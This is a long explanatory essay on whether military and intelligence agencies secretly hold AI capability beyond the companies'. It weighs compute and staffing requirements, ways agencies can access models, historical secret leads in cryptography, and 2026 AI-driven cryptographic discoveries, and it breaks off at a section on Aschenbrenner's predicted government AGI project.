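# Whether defense and intelligence agencies hold undisclosed frontier AI capability

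## What the claim says and what a frontier model requires

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability anyone has reached at a given date. The publicly known ones come from companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some people believe that military and intelligence agencies secretly have AI that is as good or better. There are several versions of this belief, and they differ considerably in what would have to be true and in what outsiders would probably have noticed by now if they were correct.

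The absence of such a model from the public record does not prove that none exists. Agencies and AI companies both keep secrets, and companies typically use a large model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 and released it the following March. During those months, almost nobody outside the company used OpenAI's best model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that Anthropic more recently withheld the first version of its Mythos model from the public out of concern over its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

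"Better than the companies" can mean better than any model the public can use, or better than any model the companies have in house. The first standard is much easier to meet, since an agency that borrowed a company's internal model would meet it without having trained anything.

Whether a model counts as frontier also depends on the date. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month. An agency that secretly built its own GPT-4 today would have a useful tool, but it would be years behind the frontier.

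### The agencies in question

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the current administration calls the Department of War, runs the armed forces and buys AI for them. The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the department. It handles signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and electronic signals, and much of the government's work on cyber defense and attack. Under a June 2026 executive order, the NSA's director also decides which companies' models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models" and warrant extra scrutiny.

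GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, is the NSA's British counterpart and close partner. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military. It is commanded by the Communist Party and can draw on state research institutes, defense firms, and China's commercial AI companies.

### How a frontier model is made

Building a frontier model starts with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They need a building with enough electricity to run them, cooling equipment, and fast links between them so that they can work on one job together. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute, tracks such sites through satellite images and permits. Its research collection *AI data centers* describes the largest as going from empty land to operation in under two years.

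Engineers then gather and filter the training data, text that amounts to a significant share of everything on the internet. In the main training run, often called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of that text. Software compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to reduce the error. Together the weights are the model, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it to another computer.

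Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Recent frontier models take around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, this would take about 400 million years.

A pre-trained model is good at continuing text but needs further training to be much use as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to well-graded attempts. Other training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model the company released in September 2026, credits the result to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Developers also test the model. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to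 add safety tests once it saw how strong the model's hacking abilities might be.

A single frontier training run in late 2026 takes an estimated 100,000 or more chips, 150 to 250 megawatts of power and three to nine months. The chip count is the best supported of these numbers. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, and Brockman called it the company's first run above that number.

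Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using a total of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, for computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100, so a training run on 100,000 of them would need about 110 megawatts. Newer chips each do more work and draw more power, which explains the higher range. This fits with Epoch AI's separate finding that the largest runs had passed 100 megawatts and that their power demand had been growing 2.2-fold a year. Such a run would still take up only part of one large site. OpenAI's Stargate complex in Abilene, Texas, could draw about 824 megawatts in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego.

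The duration is the least certain figure because OpenAI does not discuss Astra's internals, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run by total calculations, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster might reach 40% of that in practice. A hundred thousand H100s would then do 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second and finish a run of Grok 4's size in about 145 days, or just under five months. Faster chips would shorten that, or allow a bigger model in the same time. Epoch AI finds that runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

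Staff are harder to count. Brockman described getting useful work out of that many chips as a serious engineering challenge, and most of the people who have done it work at a handful of companies.

Companies use far more computing power on experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models than on the final training run. For the three developers that Ostrovsky compares (OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai), final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research computing. An agency starting from nothing would probably need several times the computing capacity of one final run, and would need to keep expanding it, because the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. However, an agency would need less capacity for serving users, because it would have far fewer of them. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to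 serving its users, around a billion people.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments could detect secret training runs because frontier training depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and a few chip suppliers. He expected the cost of a run to reach billions of dollars soon, and five companies now hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power. But he is describing governments that monitor companies, using reporting rules and perhaps inspectors. Outsiders trying to monitor a government have neither, and must rely on satellite images, permits, chip sales and leaks. Belfield also concedes that better algorithms, or methods for spreading a run over many sites, would weaken his argument, and the same is true when the argument is applied to secret government projects.

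### Four ways for an agency to have a model

An agency can train its own model from scratch. This gives it the most control, because it chooses the data, decides what the model will refuse, and does not depend on a company that might object to a mission or withdraw its product. The agency could keep all the paperwork secret, but the buildings, the power supply, the chip orders and the disappearance of a few hundred specialists from ordinary careers would be harder to hide.

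A far cheaper route is to take an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen data, such as an agency's own reports or intercepts, at a small fraction of the original cost. Of the four routes, this one leaves the least public evidence, because the download would not stand out and the work fits on hardware that an agency could own for many other reasons. The agency has nearly complete control over its copy and can train away the model's refusals, but it has to start from a model that someone else has released. Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a narrow job, such as sorting intercepted messages in an uncommon dialect, but it cannot cheaply turn a middling general model into a frontier one. The Pentagon has begun to take this route openly. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work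 with 8 companies*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described open-source models as a new effort there.

The third possibility is to run a company's own weights on a classified network, a government computer network cut off from the internet and cleared for secret material. The Pentagon sorts its cloud services by "Impact Level", while other agencies have their own rules. Level 6 is for classified data, and Level 7, the strictest, is for top-secret and other highly sensitive material. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, with its model Claude running inside secure military networks hosted by the contractor Palantir. Eight other companies have since signed agreements covering Levels 6 and 7.

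Under this arrangement, the agency's questions and the model's answers can stay inside the network, where the company cannot see them. The agency still does not own the model. The company's terms apply, and the model still refuses whatever the company trained it to refuse. Secrecy also slows updates. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that exchanging one model for another is simple, but any replacement must first pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office on a classified network takes months. A model on such a network can easily be older than the one the public is using. Contracts, press releases and occasional lawsuits usually reveal that such deals exist, but the public seldom learns how agencies use the models.

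Last, an agency can query a company's service, as any business customer does. The weights stay on machines run by the company or its cloud provider, so the company can update, limit or switch off the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers this way, through a version of its business service that has passed the government's security review for cloud products. Such approvals are public, and so are many of the purchases. An agency has the least control under this arrangement, and other parts of government can also interfere with its access. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls.

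These distinctions are less clear in practice. Claude Gov, for example, is a company's product for government users, and a company may tune such a model for its customer. Officials' statements can also be ambiguous. At a public event in 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean a company-run service, a copy inside a government system or an arrangement for security testing.

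### Three views, and what each would have agencies hiding

The secret-program view is that an agency has trained models that match or beat those of AI companies. The customer view is that the companies have the most capable models and agencies buy or borrow them. The special-access view is that agencies' hidden advantage comes from early, less restricted or specially tuned versions of company models, and from narrow systems of their own.

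People on all three sides can agree that agencies have undisclosed capability, meaning an AI ability that the public record does not show, and still disagree about nearly everything else. If the secret-program view is right, outsiders do not know that the model's weights or the data center that produced them exist. If the customer view is right, outsiders know about the model but not how an agency uses it, including which data the agency feeds it, on which networks, and for what purpose. That secret use can matter a great deal, since an analyst using an ordinary model to read exceptional intercepts may learn things that no member of the public could find out, but it would not put the agency ahead of the companies in AI.

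The special-access view holds that the undisclosed capability is the difference between the version of a model that agencies use and the version the public uses. Astra illustrates how large that difference can be. At launch, the public version refused to write working demonstrations of how to exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI, expert testers who ran Astra without those safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run arbitrary code in hardened web browsers. Two users of the same model can therefore have very different capabilities without either having trained a model. Early access can also create a difference. The June 2026 order provides for a voluntary scheme in which the government may get qualifying models up to 30 days before a developer's other trusted partners do.

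If a thorough search found no spare chips and no unexplained power demand, that would be strong evidence against a secret training program but almost no evidence against special access, because lifting a model's restrictions takes a company's consent and hardly any hardware. More than one view can be true at once, since an agency may buy the standard product for its office staff and have a less restricted version for its hackers. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA uses or whether any developer has given it an unreleased one.

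## The case that agencies secretly match or lead the companies

Few people who believe in a secret program have argued for it at length in print, and the view seems to circulate mostly in conversation. It still deserves serious consideration, because agencies have been years ahead of everyone else before, in work that outsiders learned of only decades later. They also have large secret budgets. The US intelligence budget for 2013, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked, was $52.6 billion. Agencies hold data that no company can buy, including phone calls in languages that barely appear on the internet. And an agency that had trained a frontier model would probably keep it secret.

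Silence from the agencies can't make a secret program more likely, because an agency without one would also keep quiet. If outsiders look for a program and find nothing, that counts against it, but how much depends on how well the program could hide. Suppose outsiders would notice a program of a certain size four times out of five. If they find nothing, the odds that it exists fall to a fifth of what they were. A couple of mathematicians working on paper would be almost undetectable, so finding no sign of them would barely change the odds. Historical cases help with this judgment because they show what kind of work agencies have managed to hide, and for how long.

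### Secret leads that were real

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and governments spent heavily on delivering keys by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, wrote an internal paper proving that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle. He had read a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories about a phone scrambler. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line and can subtract it because they know what they added, while an eavesdropper can't make out the speech. Ellis saw that the recipient of a digital message could do something similar by publishing one key that locks messages and keeping secret another that unlocks them, which is the idea of public-key cryptography. He had no practical way to make such a pair of keys.

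Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, found a way in November 1973, soon after he joined GCHQ. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, *n*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *n*, and sends the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily undo this, but anyone else would have to factor *n*, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer when the primes are large enough. Cocks later told the writer Simon Singh that working this out took him no more than half an hour.

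Outsiders later made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in 1976, about six years after GCHQ had it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found essentially the same system as Cocks's in 1977, less than four years after him, and it became famous as RSA. GCHQ did not disclose its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It gained little from its lead because the computers of the time were too slow to make the method practical. Companies later built secure internet commerce on the MIT version.

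The lead behind the Data Encryption Standard (DES) lasted longer. IBM designed this cipher with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977 to protect unclassified data. IBM would not explain how it had chosen the cipher's eight core lookup tables, and many cryptographers suspected a back door.

In 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and tracks how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. If some differences come out more often than chance would allow, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. The method was highly effective against several other ciphers. DES resisted it surprisingly well, and even small changes to its tables made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained that IBM had known about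 the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. IBM kept the method secret after talks with the NSA, which wanted to preserve an American advantage. The NSA was therefore at least 16 years ahead of public research, though IBM shared that lead.

The lead was also uneven. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, and the DES tables have no special resistance to it. IBM's designers had presumably not thought of it, and nobody outside the NSA knows whether the agency had.

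In a smaller example, the NSA designed a hash function, which reduces any file to a short fingerprint, and the government published it in 1993. Two years later the NSA replaced it with a version that differed by a single operation, without describing the flaw. In 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that worked against the original but not the replacement, so the agency's lead on this problem was about three years. In 2005 a team from Shandong University in China found a serious weakness in the replacement as well.

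CORONA, the first American spy-satellite program, is the closest precedent for a secret data center because it needed heavy equipment. President Eisenhower approved it in 1958, and the CIA and the Air Force ran it together. The satellites carried cameras and dropped their film in capsules that aircraft caught in midair. Nobody could hide the rockets going up from California, so the Air Force named the satellites Discoverer and said they carried scientific experiments. The first film to come back, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. By the time the program ended in 1972, the cameras could pick out objects about two meters across. Landsat 1, the first civilian satellite of its kind, went up that year and could make out little smaller than 80 meters. President Clinton released more than 800,000 CORONA images in 1995.

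A government can therefore run a large industrial project for years under a false description, and an agency might in principle do the same with a data center. But CORONA was only partly secret. Newspapers wrote about spy satellites from the beginning, and the Soviet Union complained about them at the United Nations. The cameras, the targets and the quality of the pictures stayed hidden.

Historians can study only the secrets that have come out, so any lead an agency still holds is missing from this list. Agencies also tend to release their triumphs more willingly than their failures, which biases the list in the other direction.

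### What the Snowden documents revealed

The documents that Snowden took from the NSA in 2013 are a fairer sample in one respect, because the agency didn't pick them to impress outsiders. Several are about quantum computing and machine learning, and their dates allow comparison with published science.

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and most other public-key systems then in use. Steven Rich and Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported in January 2014 that the NSA was trying to build one as part of a $79.7 million research program called Penetrating Hard Targets. The program's goal for 2013 was full control over two semiconductor qubits, the basic units of such a machine. A Harvard group had already published an experiment that entangled two semiconductor qubits in 2012, and a group in Innsbruck had entangled 14 qubits made from trapped ions in 2011. The NSA was roughly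 keeping pace with universities on semiconductor qubits, a difficult part of the field. Breaking RSA would have taken thousands of nearly perfect qubits, and neither the agency nor anyone else was close to building that many.

SKYNET was a program for finding al-Qaeda couriers from phone records. The Intercept published slides about it in 2015, most of them from 2012. Analysts had records for about 55 million phone numbers in Pakistan and described each phone by some 80 features of its movements and calls. They then trained a random forest, a program in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer, to pick out phones used like those of seven known couriers. Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, had published the method in 2001, and software for it was publicly available.

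The results were also unreliable. At its best setting, the program missed half of the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.008% of everyone else, or 4,400 people in a population of 55 million. The highest scorer in one test was Ahmad Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad, whose job involved traveling to meet militants. The human-rights statistician Patrick Ball told Ars Technica in 2016 that the NSA had too few known couriers to train or test such a program properly.

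In autumn 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two video-game graphics cards. That result did more than any other to start the current era of AI. No published Snowden document shows the NSA doing anything comparable, and the agency's advantage in SKYNET came from the phone records it had.

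The speech-to-text documents are similar. Dan Froomkin of The Intercept reported in 2015 that the NSA had been turning intercepted calls into searchable text since at least 2004, using a system called RHINEHART and later better ones. The transcripts were rough, but analysts could search them for a keyword and then listen to the call. Few outsiders had realized that the agency could do this on such a scale, so it was a real undisclosed capability, but it did not depend on unknown science. Speech researchers everywhere were struggling with ordinary conversation in the 2000s, and the big improvement of that period came from outside the agency. In 2011 a group at Microsoft published a neural network that cut the error rate on a standard set of phone conversations from about 27% to 18.5%.

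The comparison is limited because Snowden's documents stop in 2013, journalists have published only some of them, and the NSA kept its most sensitive code-breaking results in compartments that he apparently could not open. Another case from the same period did reveal some original mathematics. Flame, a spying program found on computers in the Middle East in 2012, used a forged Microsoft certificate to spread. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame. When the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens analyzed the forged certificate, he found an unpublished variant of an attack on a hash function. But he and other academics had published their own version in 2007 and used it to forge a certificate in 2008. Flame's makers had worked separately from the best outside researchers and at about the same level.

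### Code-breaking in 2026

If agencies still have a hidden scientific lead anywhere, it is most likely in code-breaking. The NSA and GCHQ specialize in it, and it still depends heavily on mathematical ideas that a small group can keep secret. In 2026, the companies' AI models produced several results in the same area.

One of them settled an old suspicion about the NSA. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer alternative to RSA, uses equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of recommended curves. For each curve, the NSA had supplied a "seed", an arbitrary number from which a hash function produces *b*, but it had never explained where the seeds came from. The hash function makes it hard to choose a seed that gives a particular curve, but the NSA could have tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness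 that only its own staff knew about. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had reason to wonder, because the NSA did put a back door into a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds by hashing a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes one remembered version, "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The company's model found that the seeds instead came from drand48, a random number generator on ordinary Unix computers, initialized with the clock time. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, dates from the early hours of August 16, 1997.

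Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds. He then calculated how many choices it left for someone trying to rig the curves. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Valsorda allowed for 16 possible curves from each starting time, to cover some rejected seeds that he could not explain, which gives about 2³⁰, or a billion, choices. The best-known theory of how the NSA might have rigged the curves needed 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times as many. The NSA therefore did not have the secret that some people had attributed to it for a quarter of a century, at least in that form.

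The other result concerns 1,024-bit RSA keys, an old size that some equipment still uses. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with human cryptographers, found more efficient ways to forge signatures made with such keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. A few weeks earlier, another group had also made forgery practical with 1,024-bit keys, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*.

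Nobody outside the NSA knows whether it already had DeepMind's methods. It may not have needed them, because an agency with enough money could have broken some common encryption using publicly known methods. The largest number from the RSA challenge that anyone has publicly factored has 896 bits. An Anthropic researcher factored it in September 2026 with Claude's help and idle GPUs (Ivezic 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). By the standard formula for the best known factoring method, a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much work, which a rich agency could have afforded years ago. In 2015, a team of academics calculated that a machine costing a few hundred million dollars could break one 1,024-bit prime a year in Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a common way to set up encrypted connections. Many servers shared the same few primes, so each break would have opened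 a lot of traffic, and the team argued that some of the Snowden documents fit with the NSA having done this.

A more serious disclosure followed on December 2, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but said there was no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The details remain secret. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's advice on what to replace first that elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size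 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He includes Curve25519, a popular design that the NSA had no part in, so the problem would lie in the mathematics, not in the seeds.

*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for a hidden lead. "I suspect the Recent Discovery is not new, but a rediscovery," Wang writes. His evidence is the NSA's behavior. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms and began requiring 384-bit curves, which have a much larger safety margin. Yet it brought back RSA at a key size about as strong as P-256 was supposed to be. It also told suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. Later the NSA and GCHQ resisted plans to combine elliptic curves with newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, although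 keeping both seems to add protection for little effort. Wang thinks all this makes sense if the NSA had an expensive but workable attack on 256-bit curves. He adds that Alfred Menezes, an expert on elliptic curves who co-wrote a well-known paper on the NSA's 2015 decision, suspects the same.

The theory is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The NSA's explanation in 2015 was that quantum computers would eventually defeat elliptic curves, and that old RSA systems would stay in use longer than it had planned. Wang replies that quantum computers threaten RSA too. That is true, but replacing working RSA equipment twice would have been expensive. He also thinks it telling that the NSA now trusts 384-bit curves as a stopgap against a supposedly new attack. However, the agency was pointing people to a list it already had. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA had never approved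 the algorithms it told operators to remove for national security systems, or no longer approved them.

If Wang is right, the NSA was at least 11 years ahead in one branch of mathematics until private companies' models caught up. That would be impressive code-breaking, but it is little evidence of whether the agency has AI of its own to match those models. Wang doubts that such leads can last, arguing that "there are no maths secrets anymore" because a Chinese model would probably find any given result within months to a year.

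The agencies' reaction does not settle the question either. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies' unexpectedly fast progress "spooked the NSA" and that the administration asked them to pause this line of work. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). An agency might well be alarmed because it was taken by surprise or because it was about to lose a secret. The story resembles the NSA's dealings with IBM in the 1970s, but it became public much sooner. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis to itself until outsiders found it in 1990, whereas the talks with the AI companies date back to the summer of 2026, according to VandeHei, and were in the news by December.

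### Whether the old conditions hold for frontier AI

Ellis, Cocks and the DES designers had very few rivals. Open research on cryptography hardly existed in the early 1970s, and the NSA tried to keep it small. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineering society to warn that publishing papers on the subject might break export law. AI, by contrast, has tens of thousands of outside researchers, and AI models are starting to contribute research too, even in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a model to seriously weaken HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. The leading companies now publish little about how they train their best models, which makes it harder for outsiders to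 say where the frontier is. But this secrecy doesn't help an agency much, because the agency would have to beat several companies' unpublished work as well as everything in the journals.

Agencies also used to have first choice of talent. A number theorist who wanted secret, well-funded work on hard problems had hardly anywhere else to go, whereas someone who can train a frontier model has many other offers. Most federal salaries stop near $200,000 a year, and AI companies have offered sought-after researchers many millions. Security clearances narrow the field further because they normally require citizenship. The think tank MacroPolo found that slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China (38%) than in the United States (37%). An agency could still hire good people, especially those who care about the mission.

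The cryptographers needed almost no equipment, and Cocks worked out his system in his head, whereas a frontier training run takes 100,000 or more chips, and the requirement keeps rising. A mathematical idea also keeps its value until someone else has it, so Ellis's lead took no work to maintain between 1970 and 1976, while an AI model falls behind within months. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a model six years ahead would need more than 15,000 times the computing power of its contemporaries, unless its makers had found much better methods. Even a one-year lead would take about five times as much computing power as the companies use.

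The comparison with Cocks has some force when applied to better training methods. A small team at an agency could secretly find a more efficient way to train models, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing. But to match the companies with far fewer chips, the team would need an improvement much bigger than all the companies' own unpublished ones. It would also have to test the idea at large scale, because many methods that work on small models fail on big ones.

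CORONA needed expensive hardware, but in 1960 no private customer wanted photographs from orbit or could buy a rocket to take them. The US government was also the main early buyer of computer chips. The economist John Tilton found that it bought every integrated circuit made in the country in 1962 and 72% by value in 1965, but only 37% by 1968, as companies found their own uses for the chips. AI, by contrast, has had a mass market almost since large language models became useful. More than a billion people use it, and private investors pay for data centers on a scale no intelligence agency has ever had to itself.

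The old conditions still hold in narrower work. Hardly anyone outside an intelligence agency wants a model that identifies submarines by their sound or picks out a particular radar in a crowded band of radio signals. Few outsiders have the recordings to train one, and training would take only a modest cluster of chips. An agency could be a decade ahead on such a problem without the AI companies noticing.

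## The case that companies lead and agencies are their customers

The case that agencies are customers starts with the fact that companies developed today's large language models with private money. Officials from both recent US administrations have said this publicly, sometimes in ways that made their own institutions look bad.

Ben Buchanan was the top AI adviser in the Biden White House. On The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), he called AI "the first revolutionary technology that is not funded by the Department of Defense". Private firms also did much of the inventing for earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons, space technology, radar, GPS, and the early internet, he said, but the government paid for it, so officials understood the technology and could influence its direction. With AI, they had neither advantage by default. He made the same point in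 ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, describing AI as "almost exclusively coming from the private sector".

Taken literally, Buchanan's claim goes too far. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded AI research since the 1960s, and Buchanan expects longtime Pentagon staff to point that out. His claim fits the large language models of the past few years much better than it fits AI as a whole. It also concerns where the technology came from, which doesn't settle who is ahead now, because an agency could in principle have copied the companies' methods and then overtaken them.

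Buchanan also worked on the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In it, the president told the heads of the defense and intelligence agencies that the recent shift in AI had "occurred mostly outside of Government", and that private companies held much of the necessary computing power and expertise. He ordered the agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities. The order seems written for institutions still preparing to use frontier models, although a facility designed to run such models could also help train one.

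The Trump administration has taken a similar view. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that commercial innovation was driving the race in military AI. He listed America's main advantages as computing, model innovation, entrepreneurship, capital markets and data from two decades of combat and intelligence operations. Only the data comes from the government's own work. "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old," he wrote, and under the heading "AI Model Parity" he ordered his staff to get the companies' latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release.

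Emil Michael, who oversees the department's AI work, said on The a16z Show's *Emil Michael* (2026) that "we're way behind in AI at the department". By his count, 80,000 of its three million people had used some form of AI when he started, and 1.2 million had 90 days into his push.

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces this dependence to a decades-long shift toward private suppliers of weapons and technology. The Pentagon also relies on contractors to build its fighter jets. That history explains why an agency would buy a model, but it doesn't rule out a secret one, because contractors can keep secrets. Lockheed first flew the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988. But Lockheed already employed many of the country's best aircraft designers, while a contractor building a secret frontier model would first have to find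 people with the necessary expertise.

### Who would do the work

Michael counts four companies at the frontier and about a thousand researchers whom their leaders regard as vital. On All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he compared them to baseball players who move between teams, and suggested that if a company lost a fifth of its share of these researchers, a rival could beat it to an important product. A secret program that recruited 200 of them would take a fifth of the pool, and their former colleagues would wonder where they had gone.

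In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading researchers on nuclear fission had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The same clue would be weaker today because the leading AI companies already publish little, but people in the field still closely track who works where.

Michael, a former Uber executive, gave a thousand as a rough figure, and it may understate how many people have the skills. In Beall (2025), *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched the American models of only months earlier at a tenth of the cost. DeepSeek had relied heavily on young graduates of Chinese universities, and an agency might likewise train a strong team without hiring any leading researchers. But DeepSeek was still months behind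 even though it could recruit openly, and a secret frontier program would need a team that had caught up.

Pay makes recruiting harder for agencies, because AI researchers were earning far more than the federal limit of about $200,000 well before the current boom. OpenAI was a small nonprofit in 2016, so its tax return is public. It paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, about $1.9 million that year, and Ian Goodfellow, who joined in March, more than $800,000. An agency could get around the limit by using a contractor, since the government reimburses contractors for salaries well over $600,000. That would attract many good engineers, but it is a fraction of what AI companies have offered the most sought-after people.

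Hegseth's strategy directs the whole department to use special hiring and pay authorities for AI staff, and it gave each part of the department 60 days to submit a hiring plan. He probably wouldn't have needed to do this if the ordinary rules had been bringing in enough people. Michael lamented that while the best scientists once joined the Manhattan Project, industry now gives them plenty of other ways to use their talents.

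The available hiring figures give little information about model builders. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government had hired probably more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024 to help it carry out AI policy. By contrast, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Pentagon office in charge of the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. However, that office doesn't train models, and Hegseth dismisses earlier ideas of responsible AI as "utopian idealism" in his strategy, so the vacancies may reflect his priorities more than a shortage of candidates.

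The citizenship requirement for security clearances shrinks the pool again. Biden's memorandum says that the American AI industry depends heavily on scientists and engineers from abroad, and it made bringing in more of them a national security priority. A government can make exceptions for people it badly wants, though. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen in December 1942, when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor as part of the Manhattan Project.

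Freedom to publish used to be one of the strongest reasons to avoid secret work. It matters less now because researchers at leading companies may not be able to publish either. But company researchers can still change employers, and they talk to one another. Buchanan told Klein that at the right San Francisco house party they discuss their techniques "to some degree". He had spent four years working in a secure room without his phone, which he called annoying. A team working in secret could pick up some of what company researchers share, but it could offer nothing in return, and it would miss much of what the companies learn from each other's failed experiments.

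### The government project that Aschenbrenner expected

The best-known argument for a state program was about a future program. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In one of the essays, *The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

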